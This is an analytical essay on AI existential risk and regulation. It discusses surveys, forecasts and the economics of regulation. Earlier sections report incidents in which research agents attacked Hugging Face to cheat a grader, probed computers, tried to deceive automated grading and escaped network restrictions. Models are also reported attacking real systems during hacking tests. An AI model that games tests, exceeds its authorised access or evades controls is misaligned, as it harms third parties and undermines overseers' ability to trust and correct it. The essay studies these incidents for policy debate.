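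Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has a fair case, because it gave the models false information and told them to attack. Two of the three models believed for most or all of the run that real systems were part of the exercise, and the research model stopped when it understood its mistake. Anthropic's case is weakest for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a company was real.

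OpenAI cannot use the same excuse. METR found that the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help the other agents cheat. OpenAI itself calls this misaligned behaviour, but says it occurred under a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

Two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism make the best sceptical case in the Breakthrough Journal. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In training, OpenAI had rewarded cheating that it failed to detect. It then gave the agents impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured environment, and turned off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The critics compare such tests to test flights in which engineers push a prototype until something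 fails. They also know of no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in a commercially released model with reasonable safeguards.

The facts mostly support their account of the causes. OpenAI's own review found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers increased during the training that produced the research model. It also found that the instructions and software OpenAI supplies with its commercial products can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

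But explaining how a model became misaligned does not show that it was aligned. Carlsmith and others expect training that rewards the wrong thing to produce bad goals, and their argument never depended on machines having a will of their own. The comparison with test flights is also generous to OpenAI, because engineers test dangerous aircraft over empty land, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. Not all the trouble started in tests that pushed models to their limits. The agents first tried to get around OpenAI's controls in May, while filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database.

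The Breakthrough Journal also objects that "misalignment" is incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores its instructions. Some writers do use the word that loosely. Calling the bioweapon case misuse mostly resolves the problem, and the attack on Hugging Face is a clear case of misalignment.

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, objects more to the proposed solution than to the description of the problem. He thinks existing laws, with some modifications, can deal with any threat from AI, and that it makes more sense to regulate particular uses in medicine or defence than AI as a single technology. He quotes Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, as saying officials can already charge companies and their chief executives for creating and releasing dangerous products.

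Existing law offers some recourse. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI, and Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach was illegal. But someone has to know about a breach before they can sue or prosecute, and neither the Australian government nor the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed theirs. Khan's point about releasing dangerous products is also hard to apply to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. One developer's agents broke into a software platform and a health agency within a month, so a regulator responsible only for medicine would have seen only part of the problem. A duty to report incidents, which could count as one of Lind's modifications, would address most of these problems.

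After the first two announcements, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that they did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A pattern is easier to see now. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Faking a result is much less serious than attacking a company, so the total is a poor measure of how often the worst behaviour occurs.

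### Evidence about existential risk

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example so far of instrumental convergence outside a simulation. The agents sought passwords, administrator rights and allies because these looked useful for getting a passing grade, not because anyone had given them a desire for power. Some agreed to experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing so that the others could learn more about the grader.

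The attack also weakens the accelerationist argument that many AI systems would keep each other in check. METR found that 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that more than 90% of them joined in. Nearly all of the agents were copies of the same model, so agents from rival companies might behave differently. But a company that runs thousands of copies of one model cannot count on some of them to report the rest.

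Other evidence is more reassuring. The agents were trying to pass a test, and as far as METR could see they had no plans beyond it. Activity dropped sharply on July 12, after many of the test runs had ended, and Hugging Face cut off access to its systems the next day. The agents never managed to fool the grader in general. They wrote openly about trying to deceive the automated grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead people. Somebody reading their reasoning at the time could have caught them. A schemer with long-term goals would be far harder to catch, but these incidents don't show that one exists.

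The incidents therefore support some of Carlsmith's premises much more than others. They make it harder to doubt that ordinary training can produce systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. They provide less evidence about whether developers would release such a system, because OpenAI shut this one down. They provide almost no evidence that such systems could permanently take power from humanity, which would require defeating people who knew about the attack and were trying to stop it.

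### Pauses

Accelerationists say that companies have good reasons to police themselves, and 2026 has been the first serious test of that claim. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that led the attack. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) calls Anthropic's pause a temporary halt in AI training, which overstates its scope.

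On September 20, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

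These decisions are evidence for the accelerationists' position. No law required the pauses, and they delayed valuable products while competitors kept working. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's theory that companies will restrain themselves when a disaster could destroy their own business. The GPT-6.1 decision is the most impressive because OpenAI acted on a test result rather than waiting for that model to harm anyone.

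The other pauses all came after an agent had already broken out, and OpenAI alone decided when each was over. It restarted its largest run on August 28, and another agent escaped its restrictions 23 days later. The escape may have been unrelated to that run, but it shows that the summer's improvements were not enough. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. By December 1 AISI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in long hacking exercises, so OpenAI had resumed letting its most capable models use tools, at least for testing. The company may well have been right to resume, but it did not need outside approval.

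### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's rulebook for handling dangerous capabilities. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on publishing safety plans and risk reports.

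The change is easy to defend as strategy. In Gan's model, one company that slows down alone reduces the risk only modestly, and a pause that lets a more reckless rival take the lead could do harm. But the same defense also weakens the accelerationist case for self-regulation. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in those circumstances. If competition can lead the company that talks most about safety to weaken its rules, it is hard to see why less worried companies would keep stricter ones.

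Anthropic paused some training in the summer, although its policy no longer promised that it would. The company deserves credit for doing more than its policy required, but other people cannot base plans on good conduct that a company is free to abandon.

The political scientist David Karpf (2026) argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that each company will drop its promises when they become inconvenient, because each believes it must win the race. This prediction is too sweeping, since giving up the release of GPT-6.1 was presumably inconvenient for OpenAI. Karpf also rejects the warnings of extinction and regards the people who make them as ideologues, so his position shows that someone can doubt self-regulation without accepting any of MIRI's views.

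### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, as part of his plan for pacing AI development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what such evaluators could achieve. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, read parts of about 1,300 unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and interviewed nine staff members. OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. Without their work, the public would know much less about why the agents attacked.

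OpenAI chose or agreed to limits on the investigators' access. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. METR could not run the main model. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR says this hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

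Investigators who depend on invitations also have to consider whether their reports will put companies off inviting them. METR admits that it knew its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, and its candour makes them more believable. But an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about this. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine the training data.

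Even with a legal right of entry, evaluators would have difficulty reviewing a company's records. The records METR examined were so long that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had been misleading. Evaluators working permanently inside a company would have more time, but also far more to read.

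### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls on its AI, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. In early October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

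The Accord covers more of the leading American developers than any state safety law could reliably reach, and it includes Meta, which had refused to sign Europe's code of practice. External auditors could also have asked OpenAI why its staff let the test continue after the alarm on June 27. The administration had spent the previous year fighting state AI laws, so accepting the principle of outside audits was a considerable change.

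But the Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Congress did not pass it, so it gives no official the power to demand an audit, fine a company that skips one, or stop a model that fails. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, which might deter companies strongly under this president but not at all under the next. The FTC could perhaps police safety indirectly by treating a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to show that the company had misled its customers.

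The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require audits, and the largest developers' audits would cover internal models like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Karpf says he would strongly favour robust regulation if Kamala Harris were president, but he expects no sensible AI rules from the Trump administration. His doubt is a good reason to be wary of letting officials license models, but a much weaker objection to compulsory incident reports, which require little judgement from the officials who receive them and could also go to state governments or Congress. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome such a rule.

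## Surveys and forecasts of the risk

People who want a numerical estimate of the probability of extinction usually ask experts, because nobody can calculate one from the incidents of 2026. The best-known source is a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

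### What AI researchers answered

*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives a full account of a survey by AI Impacts. The group wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

In the main question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

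The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but opinion shifted less than this suggests. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and only just over half gave 10% or more, so a small shift in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

People often misstate the result by shortening it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all". The question also covers disempowerment, so a researcher who expects AI to rule permanently while people live comfortably could have answered 90% without expecting it to kill anyone.

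Accelerationists can also cite the survey. AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, though 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Many researchers therefore think AI could end human control but do not want to slow its development. They may expect the benefits to outweigh the danger, or doubt that a slower pace would make AI safer.

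### The effect of wording

In the 2023 round, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and one limited to the next 100 years, but 10% for one that asked only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because the general version also covers loss of control. No researcher contradicted themselves, since each answered only one version, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

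Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts instead asked for the year every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists this kind of sensitivity among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

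Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of answers to a survey that asked researchers an open question about their worries and never mentioned extinction. It concludes that these worries are more immediate and more varied than talk of extinction suggests. According to Portfolio, only 3% of the more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with AI Impacts' findings, because researchers who worry mostly about other problems may still think there is a real chance of extinction. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

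The word "catastrophe" causes similar confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) consulted 272 experts, who saw each other's reasoning and could revise their answers over three rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. However, $100 billion in losses, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, was enough to count as a catastrophe. The study can help someone choose which harms to prepare for, but it does not estimate the risk of extinction.

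### Who answered

The response rate was 10%, and frightened researchers may have been more likely to reply. Among respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, they would make up about 34% of everyone contacted. If they were five times as likely, they would make up 17%. Even with a bias that severe, a sizeable minority would take the danger seriously.

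The bias is probably much smaller than that. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who started that survey reached the end. Researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%.

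That last result is good evidence against the charge that activists flooded the survey. But if people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as people who have, the answer may not reflect much expertise.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates strong self-selection. People who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' before it began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years between the surveys are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

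Sacks and others say that AI companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that most of the 1,580 researchers were academics not affiliated with any company. He is right that corporate self-interest cannot explain their answers. In 2023 the median answer was at least 5% in both universities and industry. Portfolio adds that the 2024 sample probably contains too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less of their research.

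A more recent poll of 103 researchers suggests that concern has not faded, though the sample is too small to measure a trend. Cybernews conducted the poll in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

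### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers know a lot about AI but have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, therefore ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that brought experts together with superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well at predicting events such as elections and wars.

| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
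|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of about eight. News reports often give only one group's estimate, as IDM does when it puts the tournament's estimate near 3%. Participants discussed the question in teams for months, with rewards for persuading others, but their estimates hardly converged.

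The superforecasters had a better forecasting record, but it came from questions that were settled within a few years. The experts knew more about the technology, but people who already think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it.

The tournament also included short-term questions about AI, and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

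This should reduce trust in the 0.38% figure, especially if it depended on powerful AI being many decades away, but it doesn't show that 3% was right. A forecaster can misjudge when a machine will solve hard geometry problems and still be right that people will keep control of AI. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction.

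### What would change their minds

The institute later spent eight weeks working with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The worried half, all of them experts, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together, the two groups tried to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds.

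One of the most useful pieces of evidence would be a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The attack on Hugging Face provided part of this evidence, because OpenAI's agents acquired resources. But they were not trying to keep running after their test ended, so the attack did not show that AI could survive a determined attempt to switch it off.

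The participants expected that a clear answer to this question would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. Most of their disagreement was about broader questions of how the world works, such as how quickly new technologies take effect and how well people adapt to danger. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. The sceptics were therefore much less optimistic about AI than their figure for 2100 suggests.

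The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, whose forecasts it can check as events unfold. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert gave a 25% chance that a government would restrict the release of a frontier model by 2028, and a 75% chance by 2034. Shortly after the survey closed, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. An observer could reasonably conclude either that the experts had expected a restriction far too late or that their forecast was still unresolved.

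The panel expects much less progress than the heads of the AI companies do. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI. So far the experts' caution has been the more obvious mistake, although the company heads have a financial interest in optimism.

### Individual estimates

Most of the p(doom) figures in the news come from individuals. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was speaking for himself and later said the risk from current models was low. Asked about that figure, Geoffrey Hinton said it was not unreasonable, but that "nobody knows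 how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Alexander collects some older estimates, and a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds others.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills everyone | Within a decade |
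| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member | 50% | "Doom" | Shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | About 80% | AI kills everyone | None stated |

Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they are answers to different questions. Only Williams's estimate is explicitly about unregulated development, and it is a second-hand report of one person's opinion. Most of the others, like Carlsmith's, do not make clear how much regulation they assume.

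The people who speak publicly are also an unusual group. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, and says they are not representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, and that those with something to say were more likely to agree. Selection can also exclude the most worried people, since someone who thought AI was very likely to kill everyone might refuse to work on it.

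### How much weight the numbers can bear

Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked the way weather forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 100 different days, anyone can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Extinction would be strong evidence about who was right, but nobody would be alive to use it, and survival until 2100 would be weak evidence. In the institute's study, the worried group gave humanity an 80% chance of surviving until then and the sceptics gave 99.88%, so survival would favour the sceptics by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would end the century just 56% confident in the sceptics.

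A large number of forecasters does not help much if they all make the same mistake. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. With 1,500 researchers and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to about five. The 0.2 is invented, but AI researchers do read the same papers and hear the same arguments. The extreme case is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models. Their agreement with the human researchers adds almost nothing, since the models learned from what people have written.

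The most worried forecasters form an even smaller circle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that several of them became much more alarmed in November 2026, and that two of the people it quotes, Christiano and Cotra, are married. The most influential new evidence was a report in which METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself. Anthropic had removed the most important data before publication. If that data is misleading, several forecasts that look independent will all be wrong for the same reason.

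Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to behave like a normal technology, argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a probability can be justified by past frequency, by theory or by personal judgement. Insurers can count past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will behave. Personal judgement deserves trust only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. Such a record is hard to build for very rare events, because a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.01% will almost never be shown to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not impose burdensome restrictions based on guesses that others have no reason to share.

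Critics of p(doom) estimates are right that the numbers are imprecise. A law that made sense at a 10% risk but not at 3% would rest on a difference nobody can measure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute goes further in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof. That is a good reason not to call p(doom) a scientific result, but governments often have to decide before a question can be settled scientifically.

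Grace replies that policy always rests on guesses about the future. A government that leaves frontier AI unregulated because the estimates are unreliable is acting as though the risk were small enough to ignore, and it has no better evidence for that guess. She does not claim the survey's figures are accurate, and thinks they are a reason for closer investigation more than for action on the exact numbers.

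This reply works well against someone who treats "unproven" as "zero", but less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who would accept policies that make sense under many different estimates. The surveys refute the claim that only cranks and salesmen worry about extinction, but a legislator cannot use them to determine whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

One alternative is to study how extinction might actually happen. The Breakthrough Journal discusses a 2025 RAND Corporation study that tried to rule out particular scenarios. RAND dismissed extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but thought AI might be able to kill everyone by secretly producing extremely potent greenhouse gases. The journal asks why an AI able to take over factories to make these gases could not also build more warheads. That is a fair question and much easier to argue about than a bare percentage.

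### Public opinion

Public polls are evidence of what voters want and fear, but very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. This does not show that the public is more worried than researchers, because "somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another.

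The newsletter thezvi quotes several polls from the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. The pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". That is easier to agree with than YouGov's question, since something can pose a threat without destroying anyone. Another poll reportedly found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. That total combines people who want slightly more caution with people who want a ban, so it does not show majority support for any particular law.

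Shor also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after his questions raised the risk from China, one of the accelerationists' most persuasive arguments. But when he ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI came 22nd, about level with crime. People who want to slow AI may therefore still vote on other issues, such as food prices.

In an exit poll, 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but the question did not cover what they wanted done about either. Voters angry about electricity bills, hoping for construction jobs or afraid of extinction could all have given the same answer. Crowell & Moring report that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which is much clearer evidence of their views on data centres than of their views on frontier models.

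The public expected less progress than experts did on 71% of the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute put to both groups, so expecting faster progress does not explain the public's greater pessimism about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Portfolio, only 17% of American adults thought AI would be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. If progress continues to outpace even the experts' forecasts, it will surprise the voters who already want to slow AI down more than it surprises the experts.

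## Studies of what regulation costs and achieves

Voters can support AI rules without knowing what the rules would cost or whether they would work. Accelerationists say regulation stifles innovation. Frontier AI laws are too new to test this claim properly, but economists have studied for decades how rules affect other industries.

### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data and gives them new duties to protect it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

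Many of the missing apps would have failed anyway, but the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell almost as sharply as the total. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of all attempts also prevents many successful ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers lose about a third of the benefit they would have got from apps.

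The study's main weakness is that it has no control group, because GDPR affected developers all over the world. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps made in the EU left the store, well within the range of exit rates for apps from six countries outside the EU.

A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes most of the exits to Google, which in 2018 removed outdated apps from its store for the first time in ten years. That March, 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps afterwards.

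This reply is convincing about the exits but much less so about new apps, because those also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. The fall began before GDPR took effect, perhaps because developers saw the law coming or because the market was already crowded. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So GDPR deterred some developers, but nobody knows how much of the overall fall it caused.

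This is a good reason to exempt small developers from complicated rules. A hobbyist who makes a flashlight app may well give up when told to appoint a data protection officer, but a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model will not abandon it to avoid writing a safety report. GDPR also made it harder for apps to earn money from targeted advertising, whereas SB 53 does not restrict developers' business models. The study is more relevant to laws that apply to everyone who builds a product with an AI model.

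### French firms with 49 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, better isolates the effect of rules by studying French firms near a regulatory threshold. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, create a health and safety committee and accept a union representative, among other duties. If these duties discourage innovation, the effect should be strongest just below 50 employees, where a successful invention could push the firm over the threshold.

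The study covers 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share that do drops among firms with just under 50 employees. Firms also tend to patent more when foreign demand for their products rises, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than others.

Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%. Annual growth would fall from 1.7% to 1.6%, which adds up to a serious loss over several decades. But the harm is confined to minor patents, because a firm that is going to grow past the threshold for the rules anyway has a reason to attempt a radical invention. The study supports the accelerationist claim that regulation slows routine progress, but not the fear that it will prevent breakthroughs as important as electricity.

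Thresholds in AI laws could have a similar effect. An AI company with revenue just under $500 million is unlikely to limit its growth to avoid SB 53's heaviest duties. If its revenue doubled every year, it would go from $470 million to $500 million in about five weeks, and it would have to turn customers away to stay below the threshold. A developer could more easily stop training a model just short of 10^26 operations, which might slightly slow progress at the frontier but would keep the model outside the law.

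### Drug approval

American drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they sell a new medicine, so their experience is a useful guide to what licensing AI models might do. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. The United States had very few cases.

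Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs a year had then fallen by more than half, and that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But Henry Grabowski and colleagues later found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold during the 1960s even in Britain, which had looser rules, compared with about sixfold in the United States. American regulation might therefore explain a halving, but not the whole decline.

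In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They attributed at most 56,000 years lost to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe. Much of the harm from drug regulation had therefore come from a shortage of staff rather than from the standard for approval. This supports Winter and Bullock's advice to hire experts before giving an AI regulator difficult decisions.

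The comparison with the FDA is useful for assessing Khanna's proposed licensing agency but is of little use for laws like SB 53, which do not require approval. It is limited even for licensing, because researchers can give a drug to several thousand volunteers and count how many recover or die, but nobody can run a trial that measures a model's chance of causing extinction. An AI regulator would probably make more mistakes than the FDA, and each mistake, whether approving a dangerous model or blocking a useful one, could affect far more people.

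### The $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates how much the federal government would save by overriding state AI laws. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at no more than $269 billion.

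| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers or tasks using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra use of AI under preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on $1.3 trillion of federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Forecast of AI's effect on the economy | Growth 0.4 percentage points higher each year | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Extra tax revenue over ten years | $204 billion | $561 billion |
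| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The saving on contracts is a guess, but a reasonable starting point for debate. If AI makes workers 15% more productive and preemption increases AI use by 20%, contractors become 3% more productive and can charge less.

CCIA's tax figure mistakenly attributes all of AI's expected economic gains to preemption. The figure is based on a fairly cautious forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will add about $660 billion to annual GDP by 2035. Attributing that whole gain to preemption would be correct only if AI added nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force, and CCIA itself claims only that these laws would slow adoption. If state laws reduced AI's benefits by a tenth, the extra tax from preemption would be about $56 billion, and only part of that would be due to preempting frontier safety laws.

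The total more than doubled between the two versions even though the later growth forecast was less optimistic. In May, CCIA had counted the first year's extra $120 billion of output ten times instead of letting the extra growth accumulate. If it had accumulated, the same forecast would have produced about $1.1 trillion in tax. Congress should not decide whether to override state law based on an estimate that can change this much depending on how the extra growth is added up.

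### What frontier rules cost developers

A legislator would learn more from data on what developers spend to comply with a frontier law. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), who work for a16z, acknowledge in *The Evidence Gap* that such evidence is scarce. They want courts to strike down state AI laws whose burdens on other states clearly exceed their benefits, but they write that judges rarely have systematic data on either. They propose that every state AI law come with an estimate of its costs and benefits, that officials check the results every six to twelve months, and that companies report their costs anonymously. Supporters of regulation should welcome this, because the data could also show that a rule costs little.

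Until such data exist, a rough calculation can show how the cost would affect companies of different sizes. Suppose SB 53 requires 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. Even 2% would be a manageable burden. These figures are invented, however, and they leave out the cost of delay, which could matter more if a law made companies wait for approval.

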